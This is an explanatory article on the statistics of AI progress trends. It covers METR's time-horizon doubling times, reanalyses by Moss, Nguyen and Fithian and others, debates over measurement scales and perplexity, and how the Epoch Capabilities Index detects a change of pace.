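Moss uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to values that predict the data well, producing a probability distribution for each unknown. For the doubling time, the middle of the distribution is 4.3 months, and the 95% credible interval runs from 3.7 to 5.1 months. If the model and starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.

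METR's doubling time of 131 days is also 4.3 months, so a quite different statistical method gives nearly the same answer. But both analyses use the same tasks and human times, and neither allows for errors in those times. Moss warns that this makes the interval too narrow.

Moss also tried three other curves for ability: a quadratic that accelerated, a power law that could bend either way, and a curve that levelled off. When Moss compared how well the four curves would predict results left out of the fit, their scores were nearly equal.

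An invented example shows why the data can't distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one. Suppose one trend doubles every 130 days. In the other, the growth rate rises steadily, and the doubling time falls from 160 days to 110 over 1,000 days. If both start and end that period at the same horizons, the accelerating trend is never more than 22% below the steady one. Estimates of individual horizons are uncertain by much more than that. But if both trends continued for another 1,000 days, the accelerating one would be seven times as high as the steady one.

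Moss's average date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with the straight line (95% interval March 2028 to May 2029) and November 2027 with the quadratic curve (March 2027 to October 2028). The curve that levels off almost never reaches that horizon. The power-law fit favoured acceleration over slowing down, but this is weak evidence against a slowdown, since the levelling curve fitted about as well.

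Thomas Kwa suggested in reply that including the earlier systems would help rule out some of the shapes. Moss added them and still found little difference in the scores. The systems before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible bend that a single smooth curve does not fit well, but Moss did not test a line with a breakpoint.

### Are the 80% horizons too high?

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. A system may have an 80% chance of completing a task of *typical* difficulty for its length, but a lower chance of completing a *random* task of that length.

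Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task (log-odds of 1.4). Suppose also that half of all one-hour tasks are easier, which raises the log-odds by three, and half are harder, which lowers them by three. The system then succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. For it to succeed on 80% of randomly chosen tasks, the tasks would have to be considerably shorter. The 50% horizon doesn't have this problem, because a system with a 50% chance on the typical task also averages 50% across the two halves.

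For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

Kwa and Alex Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects the variety of tasks. METR fits it to every task of a given length, including hard ones, so its predicted success rate is close to the average for randomly chosen tasks. Moss accepted that METR had not calculated the horizon for typical tasks, but doubted that its method gave the correct horizon for randomly chosen ones.

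Barry had also built a Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as *long* as METR's. He suspected that the gap between his results and Moss's came from tasks without human timings. If an expert guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, the task looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss's model treats such mistakes as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon for random tasks. Barry's model handles estimated and measured times separately.

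Moss's claim of a tenfold error is therefore not established, and even the direction of the error is disputed. The claim has little bearing on the doubling time, because it would lower every system's 80% horizon by a similar factor.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Suppose three systems come out a year apart with true horizons of 10, 80 and 640 minutes. The horizon grows eightfold a year, so it doubles every four months. The table shows the effect of two kinds of error in the human times.

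| | Correct human times | All human times doubled | Error grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| Second system | 80 min | 160 min | 120 min |
| Third system | 640 min | 1,280 min | 1,440 min |
| Doubling time | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |

If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. The line on the logarithmic chart moves up and reaches any given horizon four months earlier, but its slope stays the same. In the last column, the times are correct for 10-minute tasks, 1.5 times the correct length for 80-minute tasks and 2.25 times the correct length for 640-minute tasks, so the horizon appears to grow twelvefold a year.

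More generally, if

ln(measured time) = a + c × ln(true time)

then a shifts the line and c tilts it. The measured doubling time is the true one divided by c, which is about 1.2 in the last column.

Kwa, West and colleagues found a large error in their assumed task times when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that contractors had sorted by how long they should take to fix. The researchers treated a bug marked "under 15 minutes" as a 3.9-minute task, but the people they timed on four of these bugs took 33 minutes on average. For two bugs marked one to four hours, the assumed time of two hours was nearly right.

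This made the horizons of weak systems far too short, since they solve mainly the easy bugs. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had 39 and 51 minutes. Both systems were released in 2024, and o1's horizon was six times as long as Claude 3 Opus's on METR's tasks but about sixty times as long on SWE-bench Verified. The full comparison gave a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days for the 2024 systems on METR's tasks.

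METR's own tasks may have smaller errors that depend on task length. In recordings of people doing 5-to-15-minute tasks, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Five minutes of this overhead doubles the length of a five-minute task but adds only 1% to an eight-hour one. The overhead lengthens the horizons of older systems most, so the measured doubling time comes out too long.

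Using only successful human attempts has a similar effect. People often fail the longest tasks, and those who succeed may be unusually fast. If so, the measured times are too short, mainly for the tasks that determine recent systems' horizons. But 26 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 have only estimated times, and if those estimates are too high, they make growth look too fast.

The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also made the trend line too steep. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. The January figures still contained the mistake. At a doubling time of 131 days, horizons doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering the final horizon by 20% removes about 0.3 doublings, which would raise the doubling time to about 137 days, well within its interval.

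A different definition of the horizon can change the slope far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Human success also falls as tasks get longer, so the system can match humans on long tasks with a lower success rate than it needs on short ones. When the system's success curve is close to the human one, a small improvement can greatly increase the task length at which the two curves cross.

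Kwa, West and colleagues had warned against drawing strong conclusions from the human curve. By METR's method, people who were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. The payment scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to another task, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard the tasks were.

### Rechecking the human times

ErnestScribbler tested these ideas in November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

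The horizons themselves were much less stable. As the previous section explained, a shared error as large as the typical spread between people would change them all by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would shift the trend line by about five months without changing its slope.

Counting failed human attempts also affects the level of the trend line much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler found that it raises systems' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest system's horizon rose by 28% and the newest's by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by only 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. Over 7.5 doublings, this would shorten the doubling time by less than 3%. To shorten it by 10%, an error would have to multiply the newest system's horizon by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the factor for the oldest.

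ErnestScribbler could not test one error that might be that large. METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, and if it gave the hardest tasks to the strongest engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they should. If the people who timed the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the shortest, correcting for this would raise the newest systems by one doubling relative to the oldest, and the doubling time since 2023 would fall from 131 days to about 116. Checking this requires data on who did which task, or new timings of the same people on both short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

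### The check with 32 private tasks

The trend could also be wrong if newer systems saw METR's public tasks or their solutions in training, which would make their measured horizons too long and the line too steep. Using only private tasks would avoid this problem, but there are very few of them.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* tried this after the first paper came out, using only private HCAST tasks and leaving out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. HCAST is the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. The contributor also distrusted the estimated human times, because METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version.

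Kwa replied that these restrictions discarded nearly all the information about the slope. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were fully private, which widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. All 32 were too hard for systems before GPT-4, so the series covered two years instead of six. The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the dates, so cutting the spread to a third triples the error. Together the two losses multiply the error by 6.9.

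The original interval was about ±19%. Multiplying by 6.9 widens it to ±131%, which includes a trend in which AI gets worse. In Kwa's check, some random redraws produced a falling line, and METR's program stopped with an error. When he made it continue, the 80% interval for reaching a one-month horizon, based on systems from 2024 and 2025, ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. With all the tasks, the corresponding interval for the long-run trend was about two years wide.

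Kwa then added back the very short tasks, which METR had developed in-house and kept private, and the RE-Bench research problems. The series could then include GPT-2 and GPT-3 again, and the estimated doubling time was about eight months, still with large error bars. This is consistent with the original estimate of seven months but too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect from leaked tasks.

Barry's later comparison is more informative about the slope. Most horizons changed by only 5 to 10% on private tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 40% shorter than measured and GPT-4's were correct, a line between the two would have a doubling time of about 144 days instead of 131.

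## Whether equal steps on the chart are equal steps in ability

On METR's logarithmic chart, an increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much height as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the first increase is much easier for AI systems. Their finding raises the question of whether each chart of AI capability has an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts of the thing measured. If a chart doesn't, a bend in its line may come from the scale rather than from the AI.

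### A curve that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian define a system's time horizon as the task length at which its average success rate crosses 50%. The success rate must fall steadily as tasks get longer, or it could cross 50% more than once. The definition doesn't specify the shape of the success curve, so statisticians can try several shapes and see which predicts best.

Their baseline is the curve with a common slope that Barry had tested for METR:

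log-odds of success = αⱼ − β × log₂ t

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is the same for every system. The equation assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, β, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16.

To drop that assumption, Nguyen and Fithian first replace log₂ t with a function f(log₂ t), which they estimate from the data. They use a monotone spline for f, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep or nearly flat but never falls. All 26 systems share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and those did no better than the simpler curve.

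They also build an item response theory (IRT) model, in which every task has its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family, such as variants of one programming problem, share the same family effect. This effect replaces the weights that METR uses to stop large families from dominating the fit.

The IRT model also allows for similarity between repeated runs of a system on the same task. If these runs were independent and had the chances of success that the baseline predicts, they would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they do 83% of the time. Two systems of equal ability can differ on a particular task, which the baseline can't represent. The IRT model therefore draws a separate chance of success for each combination of system and task, centred on the value that ability and difficulty predict. Extra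 runs then count for less, because they mostly repeat the first result.

### Which curve predicts best

Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Keeping families whole stops near-copies of a test task from appearing in the data used for the fit.

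They judged the predictions on 12 measures, which combine four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. They used the log score and the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the result) to judge the whole curve, and the other two scores to judge the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one, so the expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is set at the task length where the success rate is 80%. The three weightings are equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family, and METR's compromise between the two.

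Both the spline and the IRT model beat the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain comes from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, which can happen because METR's bootstrap assumes a particular curve shape. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the bending curve depends on the pooled results.

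### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. As a made-up example, suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes requires a gain of 0.7 units of ability, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3. If AI gained a quarter of a unit every month, the horizon would grow from 3 to 30 minutes in under three months, then take about 13 months to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chart would show rapid growth followed by a slowdown, even though ability had risen at a constant rate.

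Nguyen and Fithian see two separate problems. The first is that, within the flat stretch, human time is a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed. At every task length, a system with a horizon of 15 minutes is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a horizon of 4 minutes. The second is that, because there is only one flat stretch, multiplying the horizon by a given factor corresponds to different gains in ability in different parts of the chart.

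The effect on METR's trend is limited because recent systems have horizons far above 30 minutes. But the affected systems are near the start of METR's series since 2023, where errors affect the slope most.

### Why the exponential trend survives

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Both they and METR estimate the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

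The abilities in their IRT model also follow METR's chart closely. Nguyen and Fithian chose the zero and unit of the ability scale to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as well as possible, and the resulting R² is 0.996. The abilities are visibly closer to METR's points than the IRT model's own horizons are.

Over the whole test, a straight line approximates f well enough to give nearly the right abilities, because a system's ability estimate depends on its results on every task and the flat stretch covers only some of them. The error arises when an analyst converts ability back into minutes, because in a flat stretch a small difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in human time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may therefore be a better picture of ability than of time horizons.

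Ability in this sense does have equal steps, because on the scale devised by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, one extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task, easy or hard. If the IRT model is right, equal vertical steps on METR's chart are roughly equal gains in log-odds on METR's tasks. But this may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, because Nguyen and Fithian had none that long. Beyond that point f could become flat or steep, so a doubling from 40 to 80 hours might be a trivial gain in ability or a huge one.

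### The objection to every scale

Sceptics argue that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A test score is linked to what the test measures, which is linked in turn to what people mean by being good at the work. Even if these links are loose, scores can be used to rank systems. A pupil who spells 18 out of 20 words correctly is probably a better speller than one who spells 12, but nobody would conclude that she is one and a half times as good. Claims about the speed of progress need much tighter links because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

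The table shows how much the choice of scale matters by expressing four invented time horizons, a year apart, in four ways. Here d is the number of doublings above one minute.

| Year | Time horizon | d | √(8d − 7) | ln d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 min | 2 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 16 min | 4 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2 h 8 min | 7 | 7 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 34 h | 11 | 9 | 2.40 |
| Progress looks | accelerating | accelerating | steady | slowing |

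All four columns rank the systems in the same order, so the ranking can't show which column measures ability in equal steps. The logarithm in the usual chart is a transformation, just as the square-root formula is, though the square-root formula looks contrived.

Each additional hour is unlikely to represent the same gain in ability. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, this increase is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is only about 1.3 doublings.

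One explanation for the exponential growth in AI time horizons is that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A problem slightly beyond someone's training can take them weeks of study, while an expert might finish it in an afternoon. If each step in difficulty doubles the time people need, an AI system that moves up the steps at a constant rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon because of how people work, not how AI improves.

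### What human time has in its favour

A growth rate can matter even if it isn't the growth rate of intelligence. Employers pay for skilled work by the hour, so an hour has a meaning outside the test, unlike a point on an index. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. If the horizon doubles in four months, AI systems can do tasks twice as long, at the same success rate and on the same kind of work, regardless of how hours relate to ability.

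Straight lines fitted on the different scales also give different forecasts, so later results can help to choose between the scales. In the table, a least-squares line through d reaches 13.5 in year 4, a horizon of about 190 hours. A line through the square-root column reaches 11, which corresponds to d = 16 and a horizon of about 1,090 hours. If straight lines on one scale keep predicting new systems well, that is a good reason to forecast with it. So far the evidence is limited, since Moss found that steady and accelerating curves fit METR's past data about equally well.

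METR's chart supports a claim about the length of the tasks that AI can complete in software and similar work, but the sceptics are right that it doesn't measure AI ability in general. How far the claim extends to other work depends on whether the time humans need for a task also predicts AI success there.

### Human time in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Systems released by mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, its horizon doubling about every 20 months. For driving, METR treated an hour without the driver taking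 over as success on a one-hour task.

The method works only if longer tasks are harder for AI, and METR dropped a benchmark if this relationship was too weak for more than half of the systems. The threshold was a slope of 0.25, at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

Questions about videos failed the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mainly because video length matters so little. METR then measured only the parts of each video that a question was about. On 3,000 questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that length, with a 95% interval that included zero. However, video length is a poor stand-in for the time a person needs to answer, because a person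 can skip through a long video.

The relationship between task length and AI performance can also disappear as AI improves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best systems did about as well on questions that take experts a long time as on quicker ones, so their time horizons on that test have little meaning.

When a benchmark published only overall scores, METR couldn't estimate the slope, so it assumed 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It checked this assumption on LiveCodeBench, a programming test for which it also had more detailed results. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 made the horizon calculated from the high scores of OpenAI's o4-mini too long and made growth look too fast.

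### When the doubling time misleads

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested human time on a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's list of what people do at work. People with relevant work experience rated answers from 41 language models from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person.

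Success hardly depended on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers analysed METR's data in the same way. At a starting success rate of 60%, the first figure implies a drop to 53% and the second a drop to 34%. In about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare support, the researchers found no significant relationship between length and success.

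A flat curve makes the time horizon grow very fast. If the log-odds of success rise by δ a year and fall by β for each tenfold increase in length, then

doubling time in years = β × log₁₀ 2 / δ

Mertens and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 2.7 months. With β = 0.27, this implies a yearly gain δ of about 0.36, which is enough to raise a 60% success rate to 68%. With METR's slope of 1.08, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of 10.8 months. Progress looks slower still when measured by the failure rate, which takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

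Leaving out programming doesn't fully explain the flat slope, because computer and mathematical jobs have a slope of only 0.29 in the same data. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, which the researchers consider implausible. Careless ratings would also flatten it by pulling all success rates towards the middle. The researchers asked for answers of at most 700 words and put all the necessary information in the prompt. The computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average, and a rater reading a short answer may miss faults that would show up when someone used the work. These results are therefore better evidence about self-contained writing than about long projects.

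### Agreement between tests that share their errors

METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain it examined. Nathan Witkin, who published a critique of METR's chart, argues in a discussion at the online publication Transformer that this isn't independent confirmation, because the other benchmarks have many of the same faults as METR's test. He says that their figures for how long tasks take humans are often guesses, that their tasks are similarly unrealistic and, most important, that AI companies train their systems intensively for all of these benchmarks. If all the tests err in the same direction, their agreement adds little evidence.

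METR's description of its data supports the point about guesses. The LiveCodeBench times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems are one researcher's recollection of how long such problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews. For a mathematics benchmark, the same researcher timed himself on 28 questions. METR also concedes that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and mark, which makes it easier to train AI on them, and that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where progress is about to happen.

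As with METR's own tasks, though, the doubling time would not change if the human times were all wrong by the same factor. Training aimed at benchmarks is a more serious problem, because it could raise scores on every test at once, faster than AI improves at ordinary work. The driving data provide a partial check because they come from real journeys, and they show growth several times slower, but they cover only one product from one company.

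Witkin concludes that the chart should not change anyone's views, beyond confirming that AI is getting better at programming. Another participant replied that the data clearly contain some information, and that critics and supporters should write down their predictions for other tasks and then test them. That approach seems better, because nine similar trends with shared errors still deserve some weight, though much less than nine independent ones.

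### Perplexity as a unit

All these scales depend on someone's choice of tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that needs no tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge collection of text. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token) over text kept out of training. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

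Pachocki published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits. The measure has a natural zero and doesn't saturate the way a set of exam questions does. But even though it measures prediction precisely, equal improvements in prediction don't necessarily mean equal improvements in ability.

OpenAI's series shows a very different trend from the time horizon. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. METR's horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to OpenAI's data and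 finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Using perplexity instead of loss, which is its logarithm, makes little difference over such a small range. Whether ability also began to grow seven times as fast depends on how it relates to loss, which nobody knows.

The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact of the text used to measure it. OpenAI measures the loss on a small sample of its own code, and newer models train more on code, so they might improve faster on this sample than on other text. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, but Mowshowitz considers it unlikely.

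Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers can also change the figure by how they set up training or format the test. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

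oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, with ratings from Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but rates 12 points lower. This is a worse problem than unequal steps, because the models rank in a different order on perplexity than on the index. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can't compare one company's figures with another's.

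Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress the measure misses. He studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of each one's pretrained base on the same texts. He then used linear regression to predict a model's rating on Epoch's Capabilities Index from the logarithm of perplexity and the release date. At the same perplexity, ratings rose by 6.9 index points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than better prediction. The result was similar for code, web pages and other text, which makes Ord's concern about code less pressing, at least for these models. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit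 on perplexity led those companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

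## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the search for a change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI system a single rating based on its scores on many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch has used the index three times to look for a change in the pace of progress, and each time it concluded that the best systems have improved faster since 2024. The three accounts differ on when the change happened and whether progress followed one line that bent upwards or moved to a second, steeper line. The ratings strongly support a jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The change in pace is much less certain, because its size depends heavily on the rating of one system, GPT-4.

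### How the index joins tests

To cover a long series, the index joins easy tests to hard ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which applies item response theory (IRT) to whole benchmarks:

score = σ( α (C − D) )

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the system's capability (its index value), and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

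WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. In WeirdML, systems write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, while the original ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Predicted score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
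| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates systems near 145 on the index but is of little use for measuring much weaker or stronger ones. WeirdML separates systems less sharply but over a wider range.

Tests can share a scale only if some systems have taken more than one of them. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. System A scores 73% on the old test, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty. System B scores 50% on the new test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Comparing A with B requires a system that has taken both tests. If a third system scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one, it is 20 points above the old test's difficulty and 20 points below the new test's. The new test is therefore 40 points harder, and B is 30 points ahead of A.

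In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each pair of tests needs several systems in common, or a chain of other tests linking them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out any system with fewer than four scores. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Using overall scores lets Epoch include benchmarks without published detailed results, but it makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into halves and reported them separately, it would count twice.

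A single number also hides differences in what systems do well. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for fields such as software and mathematics. Each index keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each system's capability from the tests in one field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four. It also rates each reasoning-effort setting separately, whereas Epoch takes a model's best score on each benchmark, which can favour models that testers have run in many settings.

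### Two systems that fix the scale

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other rating follows from

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, these two systems had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. One unit on that scale is therefore about 24 index points, and their main trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The figure of 13 is not meaningful by itself, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out, because it would change with a different choice of anchors. Only the ratio between two slopes, such as twice as fast, stays the same when the unit changes.

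The two anchor systems have no error bars, so every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5.1 is close to an anchor, and in Epoch's September 2026 data its 90% interval is only 2.3 points wide. Uncertainty about the gap between the anchors matters more for systems far from both. If the true gap is 10% smaller than the estimate, a system rated 110 would move to about 108, while one rated 128 would hardly move.

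Early systems are far from the anchors, and they also have fewer scores. When Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, it included some systems with only three scores. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a large language model from January 2022, ran from 94 to 127, which is equivalent to more than two years of recent progress. GPT-4's interval was 18 points wide in that dataset. By September 2026 it had narrowed to 9 points, which is still wide compared with the changes analysts are trying to detect.

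### Old ratings can change

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result can change the rating of a system that nobody has retested. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause such revisions, because nearly every system does badly on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their formula overestimates the difficulty of such tests. When stronger systems score well, the difficulty estimate changes, and so do the ratings of all the systems that took the test. The set of tests also changes, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven new benchmarks had begun to count towards the index.

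These revisions can change the order of systems. In Epoch's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 154.0 and GPT-5.2 152.0. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 had risen to 153.3. The list of record-setting systems may therefore differ between downloads, even for dates long past.

Epoch changed the ECI method on 4 November 2026, after all three trend analyses. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version assumes that scores vary around the formula's prediction according to a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes such scores to 0.1% or 99.9%. Less than two weeks later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the ratings depend on these replacement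 values. Ratings from before and after the switch should therefore not go into one trend line unless Epoch has recalculated them all.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* was the first of the three analyses. It covers 149 systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch fitted a line with one bend to these 17 points:

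rating = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before date T. After T, the last term adds c to the slope, so the two parts always meet at T. A computer tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as steep.

Extra parameters can only improve a fit, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a price for each one:

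BIC = n ln(sum of squared errors / n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. The straight line has two parameters, and the bent one has four (a, b, c and T). With 17 points, the two extra parameters add 2 × ln 17, or 5.7, to the BIC. The bend must therefore reduce the squared error by at least 28% to lower the BIC overall. Epoch's BIC values, 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one, imply a reduction of about 40%.

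Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who began with even odds would now give the bend a probability of about 85%. When Epoch resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC about 80% of the time. This is moderate evidence against a straight line only, because Epoch did not compare the bend with a smooth curve in this analysis.

The April date is very uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for it runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The slope before the bend also relies on weak data. Four of the 17 data points predate GPT-4 and have intervals 18 to 33 index points wide, but the fit gives them the same weight as the others.

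One point near the bend may have the wrong date. The first dataset has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated 132.3 and dated May 2024. The September 2026 data list a May version, rated 127.2, and a September version, rated 132.7, separately. If the first analysis mostly used scores from the later version, it recorded about five points of progress four months too early, which would pull the bend towards an earlier date.

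Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval for the date of the bend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem and adds that several non-reasoning models already lie on the steeper part of the line.

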